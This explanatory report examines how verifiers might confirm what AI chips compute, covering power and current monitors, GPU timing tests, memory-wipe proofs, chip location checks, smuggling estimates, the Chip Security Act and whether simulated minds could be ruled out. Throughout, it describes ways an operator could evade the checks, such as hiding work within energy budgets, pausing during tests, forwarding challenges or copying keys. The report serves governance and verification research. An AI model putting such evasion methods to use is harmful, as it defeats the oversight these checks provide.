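| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not one just switched on. | 0.059 |

β falls to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the clock speed, because a chip needs a higher voltage to run faster and then uses more energy per operation. No trusted method for reading the clock is ready for use, and without one, re-running the work leaves β at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might eventually help, because circuits give off radio waves at their switching frequency.

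The verifier's chips must also use about as much energy as the operator's for the same work. Kimpson and colleagues found differences of 2% to 3% between A100s of the same model and assumed a slightly larger gap for the calculation. With chips from different manufacturers, they estimate β might be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

The largest improvement after that comes from assuming that the operator's hidden work resembles a real language model. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiment multiplied zeros, which accomplishes nothing. When the researchers instead measured part of a real language model, each operation took at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much, so the same slack in the energy budget allows only a fifth as many hidden operations. The assumption is reasonable if the verifier is looking for a hidden language model of that type, but another useful program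 might take less energy, and nobody has measured what a simulated mind would need.

For one chip over the example's 720 hours, 0.059 corresponds to about 42 hours at full speed, and 1.16 to 835 hours. Multiplying these figures by 10,000 would not give a reliable limit for the company. Kimpson and colleagues offer no limit for a whole facility, because the operator decides how to distribute the declared work and could choose the arrangement that leaves the most room for hidden work.

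Their measurements also came from the A100's own energy counter, which they trusted as a laboratory instrument. A verifier would have to use an external meter, which also measures cooling and power supply losses. The added uncertainty in the overhead would increase β.

### How both results can be true

Kimpson's monitor detected almost all the hidden work, but the calculation of β implies that a power meter could miss a great deal of it. The monitor uses the pattern of the current over time, not its strength, and its Rogowski coil cannot register a steady current at all. The calculation uses only the total energy.

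Suppose a chip spends an hour answering prompts, except for ten minutes when it runs a hidden program. It may use the same total energy as in an honest hour with more demanding data. But the current during those ten minutes will probably look different, and the monitor can detect that. Nobody has tested this, but the monitor would probably also have flagged the schedule that hid 41% of the chip's capacity, since that schedule only had to match a total.

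The monitor has a different weakness, which is that it could miss hidden work that uses the same program as the declared work, such as the same model answering additional prompts. The pattern of this work is permitted, and only the amount is wrong. A power meter measures amounts poorly, so the verifier would have to rely on other evidence, such as whether the recorded answers account for all the time the chip was busy.

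An operator facing both methods would have to both imitate the declared work and stay within the energy budget. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier could learn more from changes in power over time than from the total alone, but no experiment has shown how much this would reduce β. Such an experiment would need an operator who keeps adjusting the hidden work until both methods miss it. It would also need many chips working together, whereas the experiments with the current probe each used a single H200, supplied by the same engineering firm.

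## Can a chip show that it has no room for other work?

A power meter is a poor measure of how much work a chip does, so a verifier might instead try to leave the chip no room for hidden work. The verifier would give the chip a task that needs all its memory or all its arithmetic units, with a deadline the chip can meet only if it does nothing else. Researchers have built such tests for single machines. A pass shows the chip's state only during the test, and it can be misleading if another machine helped with the answer.

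### The second environment

An attestation report can be valid even if the hypervisor has started a second, unreported environment on the same machine. The hardware isolates the two environments, and Gloria Z points out that the second could run a different model or bypass all monitoring. The second environment could use a different GPU in the same server, take over a GPU when the first has finished with it, or use part of one, since cloud software can divide a GPU among several virtual machines.

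Even a small share of a large data center adds up. In Gloria Z's example, an operator has 10,000 GPUs that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and diverts 1% of their capacity:

0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations a second

A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a "strict threshold" of 10^24 operations. Gloria Z estimates very roughly that the operator would reach it in about 100 days (10^7 seconds, or 116 days, before rounding). A real run would take longer because training rarely runs at a chip's top speed.

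The verifier may not be able to find the missing 1% by subtracting the declared work from the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and so do more operations than the job requires. An operator could overstate this repetition and use the difference for something else. A test that fills the chip avoids this problem because the verifier doesn't need to know how efficient the declared work is.

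### Timing a chip at full load

The idea comes from software-based attestation, which checks a device by timing it instead of using a secret key. SWATT, an early system, has the device read its memory in an unpredictable order and combine the contents into a checksum. Malicious code would have to intercept every read and substitute the expected contents, which would take extra time. Pioneer, designed for the Pentium 4 processor, uses a program that computes a checksum of its own code.

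*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) brought this method to GPUs. The verifier sends a random number to each of the 108 multiprocessors (groups of cores) on an NVIDIA A100. The test program reads its own code in an order that depends on these numbers and computes a checksum, keeping the arithmetic units as busy and the registers as full as possible. The verifier accepts the result if it is correct and arrives on time. The program has to be as fast as the chip allows, or an operator could write a faster version and use the time saved for other work.

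The best version ran at 99% of the chip's peak speed and took 0.4941 seconds on average. When Ivanov and colleagues added a single instruction that did nothing, the average rose to 0.4977 seconds. They set the limit at 0.4964 seconds, and the fastest run with the extra instruction took 0.4966, so they could detect even this change, though by only 0.2 milliseconds. They also assume that the verifier knows the chip's clock speed. An operator who secretly ran the chip 1% faster would save about 5 milliseconds, more than the 3.6 milliseconds that the extra instruction adds on average.

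An operator could cheat this version too, by running an altered program while the checksum reads an untouched copy of the original. To prevent this, Ivanov and colleagues made the program rewrite parts of itself as it runs. The A100 then had to keep reloading instructions and reached only 75% of its peak speed, which left a quarter of its capacity unfilled. Adding a loop brought the speed back to 100%, but the verifier's processor then needed 8 to 39 minutes to check a 12-second test. Ivanov and colleagues think a small change by the manufacturer would solve the problem.

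Their verifier runs in an Intel SGX enclave on the same server, so it still relies on a manufacturer's TEE. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) describes a timing test for ARM processors that needs no secret keys or security hardware in the tested device, and reports that the test reliably detects one added instruction. But according to Cankaya, the test requires a trusted microcontroller right next to the device, connected by a dedicated link.

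### Four tests for GPUs

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, compares four tests that each put a different part of the chip under load.

| Test | Task | Part of the chip it loads | GPU tested | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-work | Try inputs until one gives a hash below a target | General-purpose cores and memory | T4 | Varies widely, because finding a solution depends on luck |
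| Sequential delay function | Square a large number over and over, where each step needs the result of the last | General-purpose cores | T4 | Predictable, and nearly proportional to the number of steps |
| Matrix puzzle | Like proof-of-work, but with matrix multiplications in place of hashes | Tensor cores, the units that do most of the work in AI | H100 | Varies widely, as in proof-of-work |
| Memory residency | Hash parts of a 60-gigabyte block of random data | The GPU's own memory | H100 | Over 350 milliseconds slower if the data is in the server's main memory |

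An operator can't finish the delay function early by using more chips, because each step can start only after the previous one ends. Monfared and colleagues ran up to about 256 of these calculations at once to use the whole GPU.

The matrix puzzle suits a verifier with little computing power, because checking a multiplication takes far less work than doing it. To test whether A × B = C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether

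A(Br) = Cr

A wrong C will usually fail the check, and the verifier repeats it with new random numbers to be more certain. The matrices in the experiment had 32,768 rows and columns. Multiplying two of them takes about 70 trillion operations, while five checks take about 32 billion.

The three puzzles took longer to solve when a language model was running on the same GPU. A verifier could use this kind of delay to detect hidden work, but declared work causes it too. On the company's 3,000 inference chips, the verifier would have to pause the declared model during the test or know exactly how much delay it causes.

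Monfared and colleagues also measured how the tests affect a language model over ten minutes. The puzzles ran continuously, raised the GPU's power use and noticeably reduced the model's output. The memory test had almost no effect on power use or output because it ran only at random moments, up to two minutes apart. But its 60 gigabytes must stay reserved constantly, which leaves only about 20 on a typical H100. A model with 72 billion parameters did not fit in the remaining space, so part of the test data spilled into the server's main memory and the test's answer was visibly late. A hidden program that needed less than 20 gigabytes would have fitted beside the data without causing this delay.

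The verifier could use the weights of the declared model instead of random data. The model would then fill most of the memory, and hidden work would have to fit into the rest. Gloria Z and Cankaya both describe challenges that check whether a chip holds the data it should.

Monfared and colleagues stress that their measurements don't cryptographically prove that a chip executed its work correctly. They have not set thresholds for particular chips or measured how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss hidden work. The 350-millisecond gap is large enough to be useful, but it comes from an experiment in which they moved the data themselves, and a determined operator might be able to narrow it.

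### Wiping a whole machine

A stricter memory test fills all of the chip's memory, including the space that the declared work normally uses. This is called a proof of secure erasure. If a machine can return enough unpredictable data to fill its memory, it can't have kept anything else there. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces the method to Perito and Tsudik, who in 2010 proposed sending the device enough random data to fill its memory. A year later, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs replaced the long transmission with a short random number from which the device calculates the data.

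Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* applies the second approach to AI servers, using a protocol that Bursuc and colleagues describe in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024). The machine fills each memory location n with a label L(n), which it calculates from the labels of earlier locations p₁ to p_k:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(p_k))

The verifier then asks for the labels at random locations and allows only a short time for each answer. A cheating operator might throw some labels away to make room for hidden data and recalculate them on demand. The verifier prevents this by making sure that

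q < γ

where q is the number of hashes the operator can compute before the deadline, and γ is the smallest number needed to recalculate a missing label. Amodo Design assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which the server's CPU can compute 40,900 hashes, and set γ at 65,536. An operator with a processor twice as fast as the verifier believes could therefore cheat.

Making labels hard to recalculate also makes them slow to produce. By one calculation, filling 130 gibibytes as a single structure would take 61 hours and more than 2,000 hashes per stored label. Splitting the memory into smaller pieces greatly reduces both. From tests on a server with H200 GPUs, Amodo Design estimates that filling the memory of one server tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Filling the disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because the drive it tested slowed to a small fraction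 of its advertised speed once its fast cache was full.

A related method, proof of space, shows that a computer has set aside a certain amount of storage. It would be a poor substitute, because existing versions need considerably more memory than the amount they prove, and an operator could hide data in the difference. Amodo Design's method has to leave the operating system and drivers in place, although a minimal system should keep their total size below one gibibyte. Network switches also have memory, and nobody has worked out how to wipe it.

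Wiping is most useful in combination with network taps, which cannot reveal a simulation that was already on the machines when the taps were installed. If the verifier wipes the machines after installing the taps, anything too large to fit in the space left unwiped must have come in through a tapped cable. This should remove a simulation that needs a large stored brain model, but perhaps not a short program that could build its simulated world from scratch. A wipe would also delete any simulated minds whose data the operator had not saved elsewhere, which is troubling because the rule is meant to protect them.

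### What happens between tests

An operator could pause a hidden program when a test arrives and resume it afterwards, so a chip that passes may be running something else a minute later. If the test fills only the arithmetic units, the paused program can stay in memory. If the test also fills the memory, the operator has to move the program out first, which may delay the answer. The interruption might not matter much to someone running simulated minds, since the simulation could continue exactly where it stopped.

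Sending challenges at unpredictable times helps a verifier check that the test data stays in the chip's memory. In the design by Monfared and colleagues, a challenge arrives once a minute on average, or 1,440 times a day. If a hidden program displaced the test data for 1% of the day, the verifier would be almost certain to catch it, assuming that each challenge reliably detects missing data. But a program small enough to fit beside the data could use the arithmetic units freely between challenges.

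To account for the arithmetic units all the time, the verifier would have to keep them solving puzzles continuously, which would leave no time for useful work. A half-second test every minute would take only 0.8% of a chip's time, but would show what the chip was doing only during the test. Ivanov and colleagues reduce the problem by having the test program start the approved job directly and keep control of any part of the chip that the job does not need. This protects only one job, so the verifier must repeat the test before the next. Chips that the company declares idle could solve puzzles around the clock, although switching them off and checking their power supply would be much cheaper.

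Wipes take longer but could be done less often. If all the company's machines matched the GB200 estimate, one wipe of their working memory would take about 7,200 chip-hours, or 0.1% of the month. A wipe that included the disks would take 24 hours, or 3.3% of the month. The company would also lose the time it takes to reload its software and models.

### Answers from another machine

A correct answer on time shows that some machine did the work, but the company could forward the question to another one. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* notes that until 2019, all software-based erasure protocols assumed that the device had no outside help. Trujillo-Rasua then showed in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) that a proof can still work if every possible helper is beyond a certain distance. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply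 within time t rules out helpers farther away than

c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A deadline of one microsecond rules out helpers more than 150 meters away, but one millisecond allows them to be up to 150 kilometers away. Amodo Design's one-millisecond assumption is therefore strict enough to prevent recalculation but far too loose to exclude a computer in the next rack.

Telling two neighboring servers apart is harder. Cankaya estimates that a server reads its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. On a carefully tuned connection, this difference should be about ten times the timing noise, but Cankaya knows of no one who has demonstrated it. The tolerance in Ivanov and colleagues' half-second test is over two milliseconds, so a two-microsecond detour to an identical GPU would go unnoticed. They suggest shortening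 the test until the tolerance is smaller than the network delay, which would be difficult inside a data center because the links are so fast.

Monfared and colleagues propose identifying the type of GPU from its characteristic rounding errors. This would expose an answer from a different model of chip, but not one from another H100, and they accept that limitation. The verifier could also physically disconnect the machines from each other during a test, which would interrupt any job that spans several servers.

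Testing every chip at the same moment would prevent the company from using one declared chip to run another's test. If the verifier tested them one after another, with half a second for each, one spare chip could run the tests for up to about 120 others every minute. With simultaneous tests that fill the whole chip, the company would need one undeclared chip for every declared chip it wanted to free. It would then have little reason to cheat on the tests, because it could run the hidden work on the undeclared chips instead.

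## What about old chips and chips nobody has counted?

The tests in the last section do not cover chips the verifier doesn't know about. Many of the chips a company declares may also be too old to sign a report. A legacy chip is an existing chip that lacks the security features a verification scheme needs, and the remedy depends on which features are missing.

Some declared chips have no attestation. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, so the A100, from the older Ampere generation, cannot produce the signed reports described earlier. Other declared chips have attestation that the verifier can't rely on, such as an H100 in a server with a processor that researchers have already compromised. Some chips appear on no register, perhaps because somebody smuggled them or resold them without keeping records.

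### How many chips there are

The research organization Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running, assuming new chips take three months to go into service. H100-equivalents measure computing power, so a chip that does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

Chip designers do not consistently publish their sales, so sales figures are estimated from earnings reports, prices and press coverage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% range, from about two-thirds of the estimate to one and a half times it. It covers only NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of AI computing power.

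NVIDIA's revenue gives a rough idea of how its chips divide between generations. In Epoch AI's figures, the company earned about $152 billion from computing products between February 2022 and January 2025, mostly from Ampere and then Hopper chips. It earned $111 billion in the following nine months, as Blackwell took over. The newer chips make up a larger share of computing power than of revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the B300, a Blackwell model, came to account for most of the computing power NVIDIA was selling.

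*AI Chip Sales* says that AI chips generally last several years, though the figure is controversial, and that many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, so waiting for them to wear out would take a long time. Developing new chips that can measure their own computing would take longer still. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

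Legacy chips lose importance faster than they disappear, because the industry keeps selling more computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the amount sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate and nobody scrapped anything, the chips sold up to a certain date would make up this share of it t years later:

1 / 2.5^t

That is 40% after one year, 16% after two and less than 3% after four, although growth this fast may not last four years.

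A small share of old or uncounted chips may be tolerable if the purpose is to limit the most advanced AI, since developers compete and need ever more computing power. That reasoning doesn't apply to a rule against simulated minds, because old chips could still run just as many minds after somebody else bought faster ones. The chips sold by the end of 2025 have as much computing power as 2,000 companies like the one in the example, if its 10,000 accelerators are H100s.

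### What a verifier can add to an old chip

| Group | Suitable additions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared, without attestation | Power meters, network taps, re-running of samples, timing tests, billing records | The verifier needs people and equipment on site. |
| Declared, with weak attestation | The same, plus new firmware, replacement keys and hardware fingerprints | An owner with physical access may still forge reports. |
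| On no register | None until somebody finds the chips | The operator will not help to find them. |

For a chip without attestation, the verifier has to gather evidence from outside the chip. A power probe or network tap works on chips of any age. Ivanov and colleagues were able to run their timing test on an A100 because the test does not need a secret key in the GPU.

If a cloud company rents out the chips, its billing records can help too. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record the type of chip, chip-hours, network connections and power use, and rates these records as ready to use as evidence. They do not cover chips that a company runs for itself, and a cloud company could falsify its records.

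Weak attestation can sometimes be repaired. For example, replacing an AMD Milan processor would remove the flaw that lets an operator forge reports over the network, but the room would still need to be guarded against physical attacks. Ansari considers adapting the H100's performance counters the cheapest way to meter a chip's computing, but also the easiest for an operator to cheat, because the counters were designed for debugging.

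An operator who extracts a chip's key can make another machine pose as that chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognized up to 100% of GPUs it had seen before, but only in small tests. A verifier would need to know how well this works with thousands of chips of the same model, and whether an operator can imitate a fingerprint.

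### Timing a signed reply

A firmware or software update may be enough to let a chip show roughly where it is. In delay-based location verification, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and stops the clock. As with the tests in the last section, the speed of light limits how far away the chip can be, to at most 150 kilometers for each millisecond that the reply takes.

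Suppose a company exports chips to a data center in Malaysia, just across the border from Singapore, and the verifier has a landmark in Singapore. If a chip replies after 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers away. It therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, in southern China, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum, and 26 milliseconds is a more realistic minimum because light travels about a third slower in optical fiber.

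If the reply takes 40 milliseconds instead, the limit is 6,000 kilometers. The chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Malaysia on a slow connection. The verifier can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, since an operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. An operator that wants to prove its chips are in the right country therefore has to provide a fast connection. Telling neighboring countries apart requires nearby landmarks and tight time limits. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, a research institute that helped develop the idea, uses Japan and China as its case study.

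GPS would be less suitable because an operator can fake its signals and real ones often can't get through a data center's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Landmark servers are also fairly cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration with H100s used Google's existing cloud servers instead.

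The method still depends on the chip's key. If an operator copied the key to a computer in Malaysia, that computer could answer on time while the chip was in Shenzhen.

Even with a secure key, the verifier learns little. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* notes that a chip cannot respond when it is switched off, in storage or disconnected from the internet. It also cites an analysis by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that found such a system could hardly locate a chip to within 20 kilometers even under the best conditions. The system could show that a chip had moved to another country, but not always which of two nearby data centers it was in. Nor would it show who was using the chip or what it was computing, so all 10,000 of the company's accelerators could respond from the right place while carrying out a secret training run or simulating a population of minds.

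### NVIDIA's tracking tool

The largest existing tool of this kind is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program, called an agent, on each of its servers. NVIDIA says the agent sends readings such as power, temperature and use to NVIDIA's cloud service and cannot change the server's settings. On supported chips, the service also checks daily or on request whether the GPU is genuine and has approved firmware. Before the tool's release, TRT World reported that NVIDIA planned to estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's own servers.

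Support depends on the generation.

| Generation | Monitoring with Fleet Intelligence | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere, such as the A100 | Not supported | Not supported |
| Hopper, such as the H100 and H200 | Supported | Not supported |
| Blackwell, such as the B200 and B300 | Supported | Supported |
| Vera Rubin | Supported | Supported |

TRT World reported that NVIDIA was looking for ways to support Hopper and Ampere. Hopper chips can sign reports in their confidential computing mode, but Fleet Intelligence does not use this ability.

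In December 2025 NVIDIA described the service as optional. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would make the service mandatory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the requirement is meant to let customers prove the identity and location of their chips when the US Commerce Department audits them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery.

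NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. If each had the computing power of 2.2 H100s, together they would make up about 1% of the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025, and an even smaller share of today's stock. The requirement should increase coverage, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not said when it takes effect or how the audits will verify location. NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

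The readings resemble those Rahman and Tajdari used to recognize training, so NVIDIA might be able to estimate what some customers' chips are doing. But the agent runs on the customer's server, so a dishonest customer could try to falsify any readings that the hardware has not signed.

### What Congress may require

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling, and Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether they were illegally diverted. The department could choose signal delays, periodic inspections or other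 methods.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so an operator could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The objection also applies to compute verification, where the sampling formula works only if the operator cannot predict the sample. Inspections do have one advantage over signals because they work at sites with no internet connection, as the campaign group CAIS Action Fund notes.

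The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment.

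The bill is now close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on December 3, 2026, to include it in the annual defense bill. The chairman was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

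The Chip Security Act concerns where chips are, not what they compute. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same package, would restrict sales to China and includes provisions against Chinese AI companies using advanced chips abroad over the internet. A Commerce Department rule on remote access took effect in November. Both concern who may buy or use chips, and no law or international agreement appears to require independent verification of workloads. The European Union's AI Act comes closest by placing extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train, but Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures developers report themselves.

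### How many chips smugglers have moved

The bill's supporters can point to a large illegal trade. Fortune (2026) reports that in March, US prosecutors announced the arrest of a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro. They accuse him of planning a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. El Español reports that in October, US authorities arrested another man, whom they accuse of sending over $300 million worth of servers to China.

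Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares its own estimate of the total with two earlier ones.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, a think tank | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

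Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then corrected for false allegations and undetected smuggling to reach about 530,000. It also estimated how many vendors sell smuggled chips in China and how much each one sells, which gave about 700,000. The two results are encouragingly close, but they are not fully independent because some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence.

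Most of the uncertainty is about undetected smuggling. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible. The evidence is poor. For example, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Together they implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the data was probably unreliable.

Mismatched trade records are another clue that some chips go uncounted. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

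The central estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. It would be enough to give 66 companies 10,000 H100s each. A verifier could look for a secret training run by searching for a large data center, whose heat Ansari notes can show up in infrared images. Simulated minds might not need to run in one place, and a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building would be much harder to notice.

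### A safeguard or a back door

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over what it called "serious security issues" with the company's chips. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that the chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied this and repeated in December that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

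NVIDIA's denial is consistent with its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which is software that customers install. Timing a reply does not require the ability to shut down a chip, and Transformer notes that the Chip Security Act does not call for kill switches. But a Chinese company may still worry that NVIDIA will add a kill switch in a later firmware update.

This distrust could reduce the number of chips a scheme covers. Transformer reports the concern that foreign buyers may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei if American chips come with surveillance. Buyers who switched now would lose a lot of performance, and Huawei could not supply many of them. Feith cites IFP's estimate that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. If Huawei catches up, an American scheme will become easier to avoid. A verification agreement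 between the two countries would probably need landmarks and keys that both sides could check, rather than a tool run by one side's leading chip company.

### Why a register comes first

An American-led scheme could cover at most about 90% of the world's AI computing power. *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The Chip Security Act covers exports, so it would apply to less than a fifth of the total if future sales followed the same pattern.

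A ceiling of 90% assumes that every owner outside China takes part and declares its old chips. Starting would be fairly easy because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. But the remaining 10% would be equivalent to about 2 million H100s, and only an agreement that included China could cover most of that computing power.

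A verifier needs to know the total number of chips before it can say what share it has checked, and current estimates are too rough for that. If the true stock could be anywhere from a third below the estimate to half above it, a verifier who had accounted for all 20 million H100-equivalents in the estimate could not tell whether it had found the whole stock or only two-thirds of it. A register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and somebody would have to update it whenever a chip was sold, moved or destroyed.

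A register makes the other checks more useful. If a chip does not respond to a landmark, the verifier can ask the registered owner to produce it. Inspectors can also compare what they find with what a company bought. Epoch AI describes such a comparison for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The company had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA found servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators knew from the difference what to ask about, though nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China.

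New chips can be registered at the factory. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold each year, a register that started today and included only new chips would cover 60% of it after one year and 84% after two. For older chips, the verifier would have to use sales records and owners' declarations, which are least reliable for chips that have changed hands several times.

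## Could these checks rule out simulated minds?

These checks could partly rule out simulated minds. If a rule allowed chips to run only approved programs, the methods described so far could make it hard to hide a large brain simulation on declared chips, but they could not show that the approved programs contain no minds.

No published scheme appears to apply chip verification to simulated minds, so any conclusion about them is extrapolated from research on AI training and inference. The forum post *Digital minds must be protected from torture* warns that some people will abuse digital minds on computers they own, and asks how governments could enforce laws against this. Full prevention would seem to require intensive monitoring, but the post doesn't explain how that would work. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, which reports a survey of 67 experts, Caviola and Saad (2025) write that they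 knew of no government plan for the possible emergence of digital minds.

AI treaties face a similar difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that a treaty would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but people understand the dangers too poorly to write such a rule. The verifier looks for large training runs instead, and can ignore computers too small to contribute to one. A verifier looking for simulated minds has no equally convenient substitute, because nobody knows how much computing a mind needs. If a mind fitted on a single chip, it could run on a computer that the verifier had exempted.

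### Recognizing a mind from outside

Classifiers can already detect AI training from a chip's readings, having learned what it looks like. The same method can't yet be used to find simulated minds, because nobody has chip readings from one for a classifier to learn from.

The existing classifiers also rely on a feature that a simulated mind may lack. Kimpson, following Gargiulo and Kulp, counts a stretch of recording as training only if it contains a complete optimizer update. Inference has no such update, and a brain emulation that learned might not have one either, because it might change its connections a little at a time.

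The verifier would also have to guess what kind of program to look for. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems. A detector for both would have to cover scientific computing as well as ordinary inference, and might flag most of what a data center does.

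Inspectors on site could not see whether chips were running a simulated mind. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited computations leave no distinguishing physical traces. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies can likely use data they already have to tell large-scale training from inference and to measure how much computing a job used. To check which model a customer runs, or what data went into it, they would mostly have to look at confidential code or data. Recognizing a simulated mind would take at least that much access, so the data they already have is probably not enough.

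Talking to the program would not be reliable either. In 2022, a Google engineer publicly claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness* (Hertel, 2025) treats this as a false positive, and adds that a house cat would fail a conversational test even though it is conscious. Caviola and Saad's experts expected a minority of AI systems to falsely claim to have experiences and a minority of digital minds to falsely deny having them.

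Even a perfect detector of this kind would work only while the program is running, so a simulated mind would already exist by the time the detector found it.

### Allowing only approved programs

The alternative is to list the programs that chips may run and treat everything else as a violation. The verifier then needs no examples of minds. Reviewers decide in advance which programs are acceptable, and the technical checks only have to show that nothing else ran. Attestation suits this approach because it compares a program's hash with approved values, and Kimpson's monitor suits it because it flags departures from declared work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends technology that ideally prevents violations instead of merely detecting them. Unlike recognition, a list allows prevention, because a chip could refuse to start any unlisted program.

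Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an older online introduction to the subject of minds inside computers, describes a similar idea that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate. This test has only two answers, "not a person" and "don't know". It may answer "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never answer "not a person" for a program that is a person. An approved list works the same way, since leaving a program off the list does not imply that it contains a mind.

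A test that cleared only the empty program would meet this definition but be useless. It is harder to clear programs that people want to run. In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, Saad discusses "moral patiency markers", features that make a system more likely to deserve moral consideration. These include embodiment, continual learning and certain kinds of recurrent processing, in which a system's output feeds back into earlier stages. He suggests that developers could release models with few markers immediately, while models with more would need further evaluation or a license. Reviewers could start by sorting programs for the list in a similar way. Saad warns that developers might exploit loopholes in how the markers are defined. A program without any markers could also be a mind if the theories behind them are wrong. Even reviewers who knew exactly how a program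 worked might be unable to tell whether it had experiences.

The list also restricts what people can do with their hardware. The weather scientists would need approval for every new version of their code. A cloud company that rents chips to thousands of customers would have to find out what each one runs, even if they have good commercial reasons to keep it secret.

These restrictions might be temporary. One condition that could end a ban, according to *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, is that advances let people reliably monitor the welfare of digital minds. Such advances might also provide a test for recognizing these minds, which doesn't exist today, and the verifier could then allow programs that nobody had reviewed individually.

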